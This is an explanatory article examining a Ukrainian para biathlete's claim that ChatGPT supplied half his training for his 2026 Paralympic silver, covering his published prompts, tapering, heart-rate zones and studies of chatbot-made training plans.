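# Maksym Murashkovskyi's use of ChatGPT to train for his 2026 Paralympic biathlon silver medal

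## The athlete, the sport and the claim

Maksym Murashkovskyi is a vision-impaired Ukrainian skier who competes in para biathlon, which combines cross-country skiing and target shooting for athletes with disabilities. On 8 March 2026, at the Milano Cortina Winter Paralympics, he won silver in the men's 12.5 km individual race for vision-impaired athletes, behind Dang Hesong of China. Afterwards he told reporters that he had trained with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for the previous six months and that it had been half of his training plan. The Ukrainian team was strong regardless of his use of ChatGPT. Bulin (2026) reported in *At the Paralympics, Ukrainians won silver and bronze in the biathlon* that Ukrainians took every place from second to sixth.

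### How para biathlon works

Biathletes ski laps of a course, stopping to shoot at targets. Missed shots add to their time, so they need to ski fast and, right afterwards, steady themselves and aim accurately.

The sport sorts vision-impaired skiers into three classes by how much they can see: NS1 for those with the least sight, NS2 for those in the middle, and NS3, Murashkovskyi's class, for those with the most. All three classes compete for the same medals, so to make the competition fairer the organisers count only a percentage of each athlete's real time. In the 2025–26 season this class percentage was 88% for NS1, 97% for NS2 and 100% for NS3, which means Murashkovskyi gets no allowance. If an NS1 skier takes 40 minutes, the counted time is 0.88 × 40:00 = 35:12, and Murashkovskyi would have to be almost five minutes faster to draw level. An NS2 skier who takes 40 minutes gets 38:48.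 The counted time, before any penalty for missed shots, is called the adjusted ski time. Despite its name, it includes time spent at the range.

Some of these athletes race with a guide, a sighted skier who accompanies them around the course and directs them. According to Fox News (2026), guides are mandatory in NS1 and optional in NS2 and NS3. Murashkovskyi chooses to have one. His guide, Vitaliy Trush, is a former Ukrainian biathlete, according to *Paralympian Biathlete Credits ChatGPT For Helping Him Win Silver Medal* (2026), an Us Weekly article in the Star-Telegram.

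According to the same story, the athlete aims an electronic rifle by ear, using the intensity of a sound signal to judge how close the aim is to the target.

The penalty for a miss depends on the race. The individual is 12.5 km long with 20 shots, and each miss adds one minute. The sprint is 7.5 km long with 10 shots, and each miss sends the athlete round a penalty loop, so the time lost depends on how fast the athlete skis it. Dang won the individual in 31:31.9, so a single miss added about 3% of the winning time. Murashkovskyi finished ten seconds ahead of his teammate Dmytro Suiarko and would have lost the silver with one more miss. These penalties complicate any claim about a training aid, because an athlete can move up several places in an individual without skiing any faster.

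### From boarding school to a world medal

Murashkovskyi, born on 26 June 2000, grew up in Ukraine with limited vision. Most public information about his early life comes from OpenAI's newsletter article *A pro cross-country skier shares his chats*. He did not ski seriously until his teens, when a physical education teacher at his boarding school saw his potential and put him in touch with a coach. He then trained every day after school with the coach of the Deaflympic team (the Deaflympics are a separate games for deaf athletes). The move into competitive skiing and biathlon was overwhelming at first, but he kept up his studies and eventually earned a degree in pharmaceutical biotechnology.

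In January 2023, aged 22, he won bronze at the World Championships in Östersund, Sweden, in the 12.5 km individual, the event in which he later won Paralympic silver. He was therefore already one of the best in the world over that distance more than two and a half years before he began training with ChatGPT. The question is how much, if anything, his six months of training with it added before the Paralympics.

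He is now a full-time athlete. His home is in Kyiv, but he trains mostly in western Ukraine, where he says the national base for para sports feels safer. Drone and missile attacks can disrupt his sleep and affect his performance, and he says training helps him cope.

He also brought some knowledge to his conversations with ChatGPT. He told OpenAI that he has years of experience in endurance training, and that as a pharmacy student he had known nutrition mattered before he tracked what he ate. Someone with that background can probably reject a poor suggestion that a beginner would follow. So even if ChatGPT helped him, a beginner who made the same requests might not benefit as much.

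### What he told reporters

In *Paralympics-Ukraine biathlete credits ChatGPT for silver win*, published by Reuters on 10 March, Saxena (2026) quoted Murashkovskyi as saying, "For the past six months, I have been training with ChatGPT." Counting back from the race, that puts the start in early September 2025. He said he used it for "not only tactics" but "half of my training plan, motivation, et cetera", which he described as "a huge volume of all of my training". He also said he had used it "as a psychologist, coach and, sometimes, as a doctor".

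The Athletic, the New York Times's sports publication, had the same words in a story by Sam Joseph. Zucker (2026) credited Joseph for them in *Paralympian Credits 'Revolutionary' ChatGPT for Silver Medal Win After 6-Month Training Plan*, on the American sports site Bleacher Report. Fox News also took its quotations from the Athletic, and included a further remark about the Para Biathlon World Cup in January: Murashkovskyi had won "a few medals there, and even a gold", and gave ChatGPT "great credit" for it. Us Weekly, in the Star-Telegram story, placed those World Cup races in Sweden. But in one of the prompts that OpenAI later published, he listed his races leading up to the Paralympics as being in Finsterau, Germany, and in Poland. Either he also raced in Sweden or Us Weekly had the wrong country.

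In all this coverage, the claim rests on Murashkovskyi's word. The quotations are nearly identical, which suggests that he made the statement once, to a group of journalists, and that other outlets then repeated it. Reuters, Fox News and Us Weekly quoted no coach, guide or team official on how much of the training had come from ChatGPT.

It is also unclear what "half" meant. On the most natural reading, ChatGPT supplied half of the training plan and, separately, some motivation. Reuters' Spanish version of its story, *Un biatleta paralímpico ucraniano atribuye su medalla de plata a ChatGPT*, suggests this reading, because the translator put "my" before "motivation", making it a separate item. But he could also have meant half of the planning and motivation combined. *Ukrainian Paralympian wins medal after training with ChatGPT* (2026), a report of the Athletic story by the Ukrainian outlet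 NV, gives a third version, in which the chatbot "helped with half of my training plan". This is a weaker claim, because a chatbot can help with a session that a coach designed.

He also didn't give a unit. He could have been counting sessions, hours or decisions about what to train, and these could give very different figures. For example, if a coach set the aim of each week and ChatGPT filled in the days, ChatGPT would have written every session while deciding very little. He doesn't explain in any of the reports how he arrived at the figure. It is probably fairest to treat it as a rough impression from an athlete who had just won a medal and sincerely felt that he had relied on ChatGPT a lot.

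Murashkovskyi did not give up human coaching for ChatGPT. When he described to OpenAI the first time he asked ChatGPT for a weekly plan, he explained that "My coach wasn't with me", which implies that he had one. Babel's *Paralympic silver medalist Murashkovskyi told how he prepared for the competition*, a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports his claim that AI let him learn in a new way and had replaced "classical learning". That phrase may not refer to coaching. According to NV, he told the Athletic that he also uses AI for studying, for languages and for projects in chemistry, biology and sport, and "classical learning" fits those uses at least as well.

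Other details changed as outlets retold the story. Newser's *After Winning Silver, Athlete Credits ChatGPT* (2026) said he predicted that AI could replace psychologists, coaches and doctors in "five to 10 years", but the words in Saxena's report are "Not completely for five to 10 years", with AI taking over only part of the work sooner. Reuters wrongly reported that he "narrowly missed the gold", when Dang had beaten him by more than two minutes.

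### ChatGPT and the published prompts

A ChatGPT user types a request, called a prompt, and can attach pictures or files. A large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then generates the reply. OpenAI replaced the model more than once while Murashkovskyi was using ChatGPT, moving from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. He did not tell reporters which version he used, and he quite possibly used several over the six months. Any test of a single model is therefore only a rough guide to the advice he got.

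The main record of what he typed is the article in *ChatGPT for Pros*, a weekly Substack newsletter about ChatGPT Pro subscribers. Pro is a plan for heavy users that cost $200 a month when OpenAI announced it in *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* in December 2024. OpenAI presents Murashkovskyi as a Pro subscriber but does not say when he subscribed, so he may have spent some of the six months on a cheaper plan with tighter limits.

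OpenAI appears to publish the newsletter, although the name on its pages is "ChatGPT Pro Community". The newsletter directory Reletter, in its entry *ChatGPT for Pros*, lists Mamie Rheingold, "Community at OpenAI", as one of the two authors. Rheingold's name is also on *ChatGPT for Education*, a newsletter at one of OpenAI's own web addresses. *How experts use Images 2.0 in their work* (2026), the issue of 27 April, introduces a new OpenAI product with the words "We recently launched". The article on Murashkovskyi was the next issue and was online by 13 May, so it appeared roughly seven to nine weeks after the race.

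OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, chose the material, and the introduction expresses the hope that his story "sparks ideas" for how readers can use AI in their own fields. A form on OpenAI's website, headed *ChatGPT Pro*, asks subscribers to send in at least two chats that have been "especially valuable" to them. In another issue, *A monk, a geneticist, and a race car driver share their chats*, the editors invite readers to submit "exceptional chats". A conversation in which ChatGPT gave an athlete bad advice would have had little chance of being published. Under each of Murashkovskyi's prompts, the interviewer also asks a leading question, "Why was this chat valuable?"

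The article contains five prompts, translated from Ukrainian into English, on planning a season, reading watch data, counting food, planning a week and preparing for a race. It does not include ChatGPT's answers. The issue with the monk and the geneticist also has ten prompts in the same format without answers, so the omission is not suspicious. Without the answers, however, an outsider cannot check whether the advice was good or whether Murashkovskyi followed it. The article also leaves out the attachments, which were the race calendar, the screenshot from his watch and the photographs of food labels. The prompts are undated, so it is impossible to trace how his use of ChatGPT changed between September and March.

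The five prompts OpenAI published are also a small sample. Describing his season planning, he said he was chatting with ChatGPT "almost every day". If he kept that up for six months, there were well over a hundred exchanges. He had named three roles to reporters, and the five prompts fit the coach far better than the other two. None is a medical question, and the closest to psychology is the race-day request, whose answer he found "mentally grounding". His figure of one half does not appear in the article; OpenAI wrote only that he had used ChatGPT "as a kind of coach".

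The newsletter includes his side of five conversations, translated but otherwise in his own words. In his requests, he named his races and ranked them by importance, listed the equipment at his training base, weighed his oats and walnuts to within a few grams, and described the snow conditions.

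## Planning the season and the training week

One of the five prompts in OpenAI's newsletter covers the whole winter. Murashkovskyi attached his race calendar and named three competitions: Finsterau in Germany, a stop in Poland, and the Paralympics. He gave the first two priority B and the Paralympics priority A. Endurance athletes often rank races this way. They train almost normally before a B race and accept some tiredness on the day, but they plan several weeks of training so that they are fresh for an A race.

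He asked ChatGPT which training blocks should come before the B races "so as not to burn out", how to taper (cut training before a main race so that fatigue fades while fitness lasts) and recover between the three events, and which two or three things to monitor. He suggested monitoring load, recovery, shooting or technique, and travel. His question already contained much of the answer. A beginner would probably not have known to ask about tapering, and might well have tried to peak three times.

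Murashkovskyi told OpenAI that ChatGPT turned his calendar into "a strategic plan" and sometimes corrected the plan step by step, lowering the intensity when he needed to recover. Without ChatGPT's replies, the best way to judge the planning task is to work through it as a coach might and see what is difficult.

### Counting back from the Paralympics

A coach would plan the season backwards from the 12.5 km individual on 8 March. *Yu Shuang wins VI Sprint thriller at Finsterau World Cup* (2026), a race report from the international ski federation (FIS), lists cross-country races at Finsterau from 14 to 18 January and in Poland from 28 January to 1 February. Murashkovskyi's own race days may have been different. Cross-country races involve no shooting, so if he entered only those at Finsterau, they would have tested his skiing but not his shooting.

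Going by these dates, he had nine free days between Germany and Poland, then exactly five weeks from the last day in Poland to the individual race.

Coaches divide a season into phases with different physical aims, a practice called periodisation. *The role of artificial intelligence in sports training* (Puce, Żmijewski and colleagues, 2025) describes how swimmers do it. A general phase builds endurance. In the specific phase that follows, the volume of training gradually falls, a larger share of it is hard, and some sessions imitate race conditions. A taper comes last. For a skier who began planning in September, this could mean roller skiing and running through the autumn, then shorter and harder sessions on snow in December and early January, with more and more of the shooting done at race effort.

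The nine days between Germany and Poland are too few to build new fitness and recover from the training. A coach would probably plan three or four easy days, a couple of short sessions at race pace and an easy day around the journey. The five weeks before the Paralympics are long enough for both. One reasonable division is a recovery week, 13 days of hard training and a 14-day taper, which fill the 34 days between the last race in Poland and the individual race.

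Ranking the races matters because a taper takes away training time. If Murashkovskyi had tapered for two weeks before Finsterau and then kept his training light until the end of the Polish races, he would have gone 33 days, from 31 December to 1 February, without a normal training week. By February he might have been well rested but less fit, with only five weeks left to regain fitness.

### How long to taper and how much to cut

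Coaches have fairly good data on tapering. *Effects of tapering on performance in endurance athletes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 14 studies of 174 athletes, mainly runners and cyclists. After tapering, the athletes covered a set distance faster, with an average effect of −0.45 (the change in time divided by the spread of times in the group). If times typically vary by two minutes, that is about 54 seconds. Neither the athletes' maximum oxygen use nor the amount of oxygen they needed at a given speed improved, so they probably got faster because they were less tired.

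Wang and colleagues recommend cutting training volume by 41–60% over at most three weeks, while keeping the same number of sessions and the same intensity. An earlier meta-analysis of swimmers, cyclists and runners, which they summarise, arrived at the same cut over two weeks. An athlete who normally trains for 12 hours a week would drop to between about five and seven, mostly by shortening the easy sessions. Tapers also worked better when athletes had trained unusually hard just beforehand, which is an argument for a heavy block in mid-February.

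These recommendations are approximate. The effect was largest for cuts of 41–60%, at −0.77, but the differences between the four sizes of cut could easily be chance. Tapers of 8–14 days had the largest effect, −1.47, but both sets of results came from a single study of young men and boys with an average age of about 17. The athletes who tapered for more than three weeks tended to get slower, but there were only ten of them, and they had also reduced their intensity. A coach would start with a two-week taper at about half the usual volume and the same intensity, then adjust it to how the athlete had responded to earlier tapers.

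Advice on tapering is common in the public literature on endurance sport, so a chatbot trained on public text should be able to give a sensible outline. Fitting that outline to one athlete is harder. Murashkovskyi had been competing at world level since at least 2023 and presumably knew something about how his body responded to a taper, but he included none of this in the published prompt.

### A week at Sianky

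Murashkovskyi wrote the weekly prompt because he was at the Western Rehabilitation and Sport Center in Sianky, in Lviv Oblast, without his coach. He told ChatGPT that he was preparing for para cross-country skiing and para biathlon, was vision-impaired and worked with a guide. He then listed what was available there: a gym with a strength-training room, a swimming pool, roller skiing, running trails, ski-pole imitation workouts (striding or bounding uphill with poles), "ergs" (exercise machines that measure the work done) and a stationary bike.

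He asked for a seven-day plan with two sessions a day "where appropriate", rest days or very light days, one or two key sessions, and intensity and volume distributed to allow for recovery. His list doesn't include skiing on snow, so he was probably writing in the autumn.

The plan below is one way to answer him. It uses training load, which measures the stress that a session imposes. The athlete rates the effort of the whole session from 0 to 10, then multiplies the rating by the session's length in minutes. An easy 90-minute roller ski at effort 3 has a load of 270. The ratings here are assumptions about how the sessions would feel.

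| Day | Morning | Evening | Minutes | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Easy roller skiing, 90 min at effort 3 | Strength training, 60 min at effort 5 | 150 | 570 |
| Tuesday | Roller-ski intervals, 75 min at effort 7 | Easy swim, 40 min at effort 2 | 115 | 605 |
| Wednesday | Easy run, 75 min at effort 3 | Free | 75 | 225 |
| Thursday | Easy roller skiing, 90 min at effort 3 | Strength training, 60 min at effort 5 | 150 | 570 |
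| Friday | Uphill intervals with poles, 70 min at effort 8 | Easy cycling, 45 min at effort 2 | 115 | 650 |
| Saturday | Long easy roller ski, 150 min at effort 3 | Free | 150 | 450 |
| Sunday | Rest | Rest | 0 | 0 |
| **Week** | | | **755** | **3,070** |

The key sessions are on Tuesday and Friday. On Tuesday he would warm up for 20 minutes, ski five hard five-minute intervals with three easy minutes between them, and finish with 18 minutes of easy skiing. On Friday he would do six hard three-minute climbs. Both sessions follow an easier day or one without hard skiing, and the long Saturday session comes just before the rest day.

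The week adds up to 12 hours and 35 minutes, including strength work. How much of it is hard depends on whether you count sessions, minutes or load. Two of the eight endurance sessions are hard, or 25%, which is slightly more than the one in five that many endurance coaches aim for. But only 43 of the 635 minutes of endurance training, about 7%, are spent skiing or climbing hard. The two key sessions make up 35% of the whole week's load. An athlete who asks a chatbot to make 80% of the training easy therefore needs to specify which measure to use.

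Load doesn't distinguish between very different kinds of tiredness. In this plan, Monday and Tuesday have almost the same load, at 570 and 605, although Monday has no hard skiing. The number is most useful for comparing weeks of similar training by the same athlete.

The same week also shows how a taper affects training load. If Murashkovskyi shortened Tuesday's session to 55 minutes and Friday's to 50, at the same effort, and trimmed the other sessions so that the week came to 380 minutes, he would train for half as long. His load would fall by a little less than half, because the hard sessions would shrink by a smaller proportion than the easy ones.

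### What he left out

The weekly prompt gives much more detail about the training base than about the athlete, and it leaves out how much he had been training. The plan above would be a jump of more than 50% if his load the week before had been 2,000, but a fairly restful week if it had been 4,000. *More details, less variability?*, a study of how the detail in a prompt affects ChatGPT's training plans, cites earlier research linking excessive or abrupt increases in exercise to injuries in children and in women living in the community. Those groups are very different from a Paralympian, but a coach would still check the previous week's training before planning the next.

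He also said nothing about illness or sleep. For an athlete getting over a cold, or one whose nights had been broken by air raids, both hard sessions could be too much. Replacing each with an easy hour at effort 3 would cut the load by about a quarter, from 3,070 to 2,345. The swap would be simple, but he would have to tell ChatGPT why it was needed.

He also didn't include any test results. An athlete can follow "ski hard for five minutes" by feel, but setting the effort by heart rate requires his maximum. A common rule of thumb subtracts age from 220, which for a 25-year-old gives 195 beats a minute, and 85% of that is 166. If his real maximum were 185, the right target would be 157, and an interval at 166 could be too hard to finish. He didn't give his age either, although ChatGPT might have had it from earlier chats.

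The strangest omission is shooting. He said he was preparing for para biathlon, but listed no rifle or range and asked for no shooting practice, so a plan that followed his prompt closely could contain none. Four half-hour sessions of aiming practice at effort 1 would add 120 to the week's load, about 4%, and each extra hit in the individual race saves a minute. Some of this practice should come straight after hard intervals, as shooting does in a race. Perhaps his coach had already set the shooting and he wanted help only with the rest, but a reader who copied the prompt from the newsletter couldn't know that.

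He mentioned that he worked with a guide, but not whether the guide was at Sianky. Without a guide, he might have to do Saturday's long roller ski on an indoor machine. He also left out the current date and how long he had until his next race. The week in the table might suit October, but it would undo the taper if he followed it in the last week of February.

A human coach would already know most of this or would ask. ChatGPT can also ask, and it can draw on earlier conversations if the user leaves that setting on. But Murashkovskyi said this was the first time he had used it this way, so it may have had little to draw on. If it answered without asking for the missing details, it had to guess them.

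### Coaches' ratings of chatbot plans

Coaches have rated chatbot-made training plans in several studies. The study by Puce and colleagues is the most relevant because it involved competitive endurance athletes and, like the Sianky prompt, covered a single week. ChatGPT-4 wrote one week of training for elite distance swimmers and another for elite sprint swimmers, each with ten sessions over six days. Then 23 Italian coaches and 36 swimmers, aged 16 to 23, scored the plans from 1 to 5 on how often each type of training appeared, whether its intensity was right, and how the sessions were built.

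On average, the coaches rated the distance plan 3.6 and the sprint plan 3.7, while the swimmers rated them 2.8 and 3.1. Fifteen of the coaches thought the plans needed only slight changes before researchers tested them on athletes, and the other eight wanted significant ones. Only ten of the 36 swimmers thought slight changes were enough, and nine rejected the plans altogether. Puce and colleagues suggest that the swimmers were harsher because they know what such training feels like, though the swimmers also agreed with each other much less than the coaches did.

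The averages don't show how much better the outline of the week was than the content of the sessions. In the distance plan, 81% of the 62,100 metres were in the two easiest zones, which is close to what many endurance coaches would choose, and the coaches scored the intensities between 4.3 and 4.9. But for the session at the pace where oxygen use peaks, they scored the structure 1.3, and every swimmer gave it the lowest possible score. ChatGPT had set 12 repetitions of 300 metres, or 3,600 metres, while the coaches recommended 1,200 to 1,600 metres in shorter pieces, such as four sets of four 100-metre swims.

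The threshold session, swum at roughly the hardest pace a swimmer can hold for a long time, had the same fault. ChatGPT set six repetitions of 800 metres, and the coaches would have preferred eight of 200. It also gave the distance swimmers two near-maximal sessions a week, when the coaches wanted one, and gave the sprinters one session of very short sprints, which the coaches wanted almost daily.

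If ChatGPT had overshot by as much in Murashkovskyi's week, the 25 hard minutes on Tuesday would have become at least 56. An experienced skier would notice that before starting the session, but a keen novice might try it.

The high marks for intensity may partly reflect ChatGPT's ability to follow instructions, because Puce and colleagues' prompt specified the purpose, weekly frequency, total volume, intensity and recovery for each type of training. Murashkovskyi gave ChatGPT no such specifications. The study also didn't have the raters score a human coach's plan without knowing who wrote it, and coaches disagree with each other's plans too, so it's hard to say how bad a 3.6 is.

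*Acceptance and trust in AI-generated exercise plans among recreational athletes* (Wachholz, Manno and colleagues, 2025) had a more favourable result. Its AI-generated plans were comparable in quality to human ones or hard to tell apart from them, according to a review of 64 studies, *Is generative artificial intelligence catalyzing a paradigmatic transformation in sport science?* (Liu, Huang and Shen, 2026). But those plans were for recreational athletes, and the coaches considered AI better suited to novices. Of the people Wachholz and colleagues surveyed, 54% followed a structured plan, and a quarter of those had a plan made by AI.

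The athlete's level seems to matter in running as well. UltraRunning's *Should you use AI for your training plan* describes a study in which coaches judged ChatGPT's programme for a beginner largely acceptable, but its programmes for intermediate and advanced runners "more incorrect than correct". The worst advice was about race strategy, hydration and supplements, which have little to do with planning a training week.

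ChatGPT writes better training plans when the prompt is more detailed. In 2024, Düking and colleagues had it write three six-week running plans from increasingly detailed prompts. Sports Performance Bulletin reproduces part of the longest prompt, in which an imaginary runner reports no health issues, wants to run 3–5% faster in six weeks, and has a treadmill, a breathing gas analyser and a smartwatch. Experienced endurance coaches, some of whom had trained world-class runners, scored each plan on 22 criteria. For the plan from the shortest prompt, the median score was below the midpoint on 19 criteria and above it on none. For the plan from the longest prompt, it was above the midpoint on 13 and below it on one. The study is old and tested an early version of ChatGPT, but its finding about prompts has held up. For *More details, less variability?*, 11 experts rated eight plans from a later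 model, GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues report that the quality varied a lot, and that detailed, structured prompts made the plans better and more consistent.

By this standard, Murashkovskyi's weekly prompt falls somewhere in the middle, because he was specific about equipment and the shape of the week but vague about himself. Liu and colleagues also note that a chatbot often produces differently structured plans from the same prompt, so he might have got a different week if he had asked again.

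### People who trained on the plans

A coach's opinion of a training plan may not match its effect on an athlete's speed. Measuring people before and after they train on chatbot plans is a better test, but few researchers have done it. Of the 64 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed in August 2026, two were randomised trials and five were experiments without random assignment. Nearly half were cross-sectional, and most of those recorded the opinions of experts or users at one point in time.

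*The AI coach* (Masagca, 2025) is the largest of these training experiments to compare a ChatGPT plan with a human one in sport or fitness. For five weeks, 43 untrained students in the Philippines followed a bodyweight exercise programme from ChatGPT-3.5, while 44 followed one designed by people. The ChatGPT group improved in flexibility and in core and upper-body muscular endurance, although the women in it did not improve significantly on any measure. At the end, the other group had significantly better cardiovascular endurance, the measure that matters most to a skier.

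Masagca's prompt was partly to blame for this. It was three sentences long and asked for three bodyweight sessions a week of 60 to 90 minutes, suited to untrained students, without mentioning endurance. The only endurance work in the resulting plan was about five minutes of light jogging or jumping jacks in the warm-up and a slow walk or jog at the end. The plan was also ambiguous, because it listed three sets of each exercise and then had students repeat each circuit three times, which could mean 27 or 81 sets in a session. A coach in the room would have quickly clarified which was meant.

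Pajo, Rabuya and colleagues (2026), in *A 10-week large language model-generated (LLM) versus human-made volleyball training program*, ran a similar experiment with people who already trained. They gave 23 student volleyball players a ten-week plan from ChatGPT-3.5, again written from a three-sentence prompt, and 20 others a plan made by people. The ChatGPT group improved at jumping upwards and forwards off the right leg, but not off the left leg or both legs. The other group improved at jumping upwards off both legs and off the right leg, but not at jumping forwards. Some of these results are probably noise, because the groups were small, the study tested many different jumps, and it's hard to see why a general jumping plan would help one leg and not the other.

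The results from Negra, Sammoud and Bouguezzi in 2026 look better. Thirteen tennis players aged about 13 followed an eight-week ChatGPT programme of eccentric training, in which muscles work while lengthening, as when lowering into a squat. They improved more in a five-metre sprint and in tests of changing direction than 11 players who carried on with their usual tennis. Experts had checked the programme before anyone used it. The trial is evidence that young players benefit from extra eccentric training, and that ChatGPT can draft a programme that experts will approve. It doesn't show that ChatGPT's programme was better than a coach's, because it didn't compare the two.

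Liu and colleagues also describe a randomised trial in which overweight young adults followed an eight-week exercise programme from ChatGPT-4. Their body mass index, muscular endurance and heart rate after exercise all improved, although the reviewers rated the trial as having a moderate risk of bias. Getting healthier from a low starting point is much easier than winning a Paralympic medal.

These people received one fixed plan, whereas Murashkovskyi returned to ChatGPT almost daily and changed the plan as he went. *Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (Lee, 2025) describes the closest match, a single runner who prepared for a half marathon with a general-purpose chatbot between 25 July and 28 September 2025, uploading training logs and sometimes screenshots from apps. At the start, the runner could sustain only about 2 km, at 7:54 per kilometre. On race day, the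 runner covered 21.1 km in roughly two hours and 17 minutes, or about 6:30 per kilometre.

This is a big improvement, but there was nobody to compare the runner with, and most people who can barely run 2 km will get much better if they train regularly for two months. Lee's case still suggests that an ordinary person can keep up daily exchanges with a chatbot for nine weeks and get fit enough to finish the race. Murashkovskyi, by contrast, was already a world medallist when he began. At that level, a year of good training may improve performance by a per cent or two, and it would be hard to tell from one athlete's results whether the plan was responsible.

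### Older models than the ones he used

Nearly all of this research concerns models older than GPT-5, which was current when Murashkovskyi started. The plans in the student and volleyball experiments came from GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT launched with in November 2022. Puce and colleagues used GPT-4, released in March 2023. Liu and colleagues searched for studies up to February 2026, but the most recent ChatGPT model they list is o3, released in April 2025.

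Academic publishing is slow enough to explain most of this. *A professional assessment of training plans for muscle hypertrophy and maximal strength* (Havers, Jelonnek and colleagues, 2025) reports coaches' ratings of plans generated on 30 April 2024, almost 16 months before publication.

Models improved a great deal over those years, so the ratings probably understate the quality of the plans he received. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes in building interval sessions, particularly if it can look up how coaches in the sport write them. It might also be more likely to ask about recent training before answering. But even the best model could only account for how he slept in Sianky, or how tired he was from the week before, if he told it.

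## Adjusting training from watch data

Murashkovskyi also used ChatGPT to adjust a training week after it had started. In one of the prompts that OpenAI published, he attached a screenshot of a workout from his watch and wrote, "I felt excellent overall. Strong and controlled". He said he had enjoyed the session and had no major issues. He asked what was good or bad about his pace and heart rate, where he had overdone the intensity, and how to adjust the next two or three days so that he would keep progressing and still recover.

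He called this a "quick coach-analyst loop". He usually took notes from ChatGPT's answers, then remembered the advice about tempo and heart-rate zones (ranges that show how hard a session is) the next time he trained. A mistake in one answer could therefore affect later sessions.

To answer him, ChatGPT had to read the numbers in the image, work out how hard the effort was for him, compare that with the purpose of the session and how he felt, and then revise the plan. It could make a mistake at any step, and an early mistake would affect every later step.

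### Reading the screenshot

A chatbot can misread a digit in an image or mistake a maximum heart rate for an average. The user can catch most of these errors by asking it to list the figures before it interprets them, and by checking the figures against each other. For example, 18 km in 75 minutes is 4:10 per kilometre, so if ChatGPT gives a pace of 4:40, it has probably misread something.

A summary screen can mislead even when ChatGPT reads it correctly. Tuesday's roller-ski session in the sample week for Sianky had 25 hard minutes and 50 easy ones. If his heart rate averaged 170 in the hard parts and 130 in the rest, the session average would be 143, which looks like a steady, fairly easy ski. He would need to include the lap times or the heart-rate graph to show ChatGPT the difference.

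The watch's heart rate readings may also be wrong. Most sports watches estimate heart rate by shining light into the skin of the wrist. *Wrist-Worn and Arm-Worn Wearables for Monitoring Heart Rate* (Schweizer and Gilgen-Ammann, 2025) lists wearing position, blood flow and motion among the factors that affect this method's accuracy. The readings are probably less accurate during skiing, because poling moves the wrists constantly and cold reduces blood flow to the skin.

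Chest straps measure heart rate more reliably than wrist devices. *Wearable sensors for monitoring the internal and external workload of the athlete* describes a comparison with electrocardiograms in which a strap scored 0.99 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. Four wrist devices scored between 0.83 and 0.91 and became less accurate as exercise got harder, though they are now old and newer ones may be more accurate. In *Validation of the Polar OH1 and M600 optical heart rate sensors*, Olstad and Zinner (2020) tested 26 competitive swimmers and found that a wrist watch gave lower average and maximum heart rates than a strap. Sianky has a pool, so a wrist reading from a swim there could make the session look easier than it was.

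A heart-rate reading that jumps by 30 beats in a few seconds, or stays flat through a hard climb, is probably a sensor error. Changing devices can also create a false trend. Lee, who was himself the runner in the half-marathon case study, switched watches halfway through when the first one failed. Murashkovskyi didn't mention in his prompt whether he wore a heart-rate strap.

### Heart-rate zones

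Coaches usually define zones as percentages of maximum heart rate. Lee, who is less than two months younger than Murashkovskyi, reported an average of 160 beats a minute over 2 km. ChatGPT put this at about 82% of Lee's estimated maximum, close to his threshold. That percentage implies a maximum of 195, so ChatGPT seems to have estimated it by subtracting Lee's age from 220.

*An exploratory study of maximal heart rate determination in endurance athletes* (Ausland, Kelemen and Seiler, 2026) compared the formula with the highest heart rates that 4,375 athletes, including 268 cross-country skiers, had ever recorded. The formula was about six beats per minute too low on average, but about 95% of athletes fell between nine beats below it and 20 above. At age 25, that range would be 186 to 215, although this is a rough guide because the athletes' average age was 43.

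The athletes reported their own maximums, and some of these may have been false peaks from a faulty sensor. *Exploratory analysis of the accuracy of age-based maximal heart rate equations* (Martin, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using laboratory tests of 230 adults. The average errors of the seven formulas it checked ranged from three beats too low to six too high, so it's unclear whether the formulas are generally too low. But the errors for individuals were again large, with limits of roughly 18 to 24 beats either way.

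Suppose a 25-year-old skier has a measured maximum heart rate of 205 beats a minute and has just done threshold intervals at 173. Ausland and colleagues put the threshold zone at 80–87% of maximum.

| | Age formula | Measured maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum heart rate | 195 | 205 |
| Easy (below 80%) | Below 156 | Below 164 |
| Threshold (80–87%) | 156–170 | 164–178 |
| Hard (above 87%) | Above 170 | Above 178 |
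| Intervals at 173 | 89%, too hard | 84%, right |

Using the formula, ChatGPT would tell him he had overdone it. It might then replace Friday's intervals with an easy session, and he would lose one of the week's two key sessions because of a ten-beat error. If he remembered the advice, he would also do his next threshold session too slowly.

The opposite error, when the true maximum is below the formula's estimate, is more dangerous because he could keep training too hard for weeks. But Ausland and colleagues caution that researchers have not yet established how much such errors affect training results.

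The simplest check is to ask ChatGPT which maximum heart rate it assumed. An experienced racer may already know his own from hard races. If he doesn't, Ausland and colleagues suggest warming up for 10 to 30 minutes, then doing two or three all-out runs of three to four minutes each.

The boundaries between training zones remain uncertain even when maximum heart rate has been measured. *Contextualizing the Norwegian standardized intensity zone framework in an international sample* places the two main thresholds at about 80% and 88% of peak heart rate, but these figures come from highly trained and elite athletes and are probably too high for beginners. They may suit Murashkovskyi better than they suit most people who copy his prompt.

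Zone numbers can also be ambiguous. ChatGPT gave Lee a range for zone 2, the main zone for easy endurance training, of about 65–75% of maximum heart rate, or 127–146 beats per minute if his maximum was 195. But one week's plan labelled both an easy run at 135–145 and a long run at 145–155 as zone 2. The long run may have been sensible, because *Zone 2 Intensity*, a study of 50 people, includes 82% of maximum among its markers for the zone and found that the boundaries varied a lot between people. But a user following the first definition would think the long run was too hard, so it's safer to ask for targets in beats per minute.

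### Terrain, purpose and mood

A heart rate of 173 might be right for threshold intervals but far too high for a recovery day. Murashkovskyi didn't name the type of session in his prompt, although ChatGPT might have known it from earlier in the conversation. He also didn't say whether he was on snow, roller skis or foot, or how hilly the route was.

Without those details, ChatGPT could easily misjudge his pace. Lee tracked his fitness by dividing speed by heart rate, which is reasonable for a runner on similar routes. A skier who averages 18 km/h at 150 beats a minute would score 0.12. On wet snow, the same effort might produce only 15 km/h, and the score would drop 17% to 0.10 with no change in fitness. If ChatGPT comments on a skier's pace without asking about the snow, the skier should probably ignore it.

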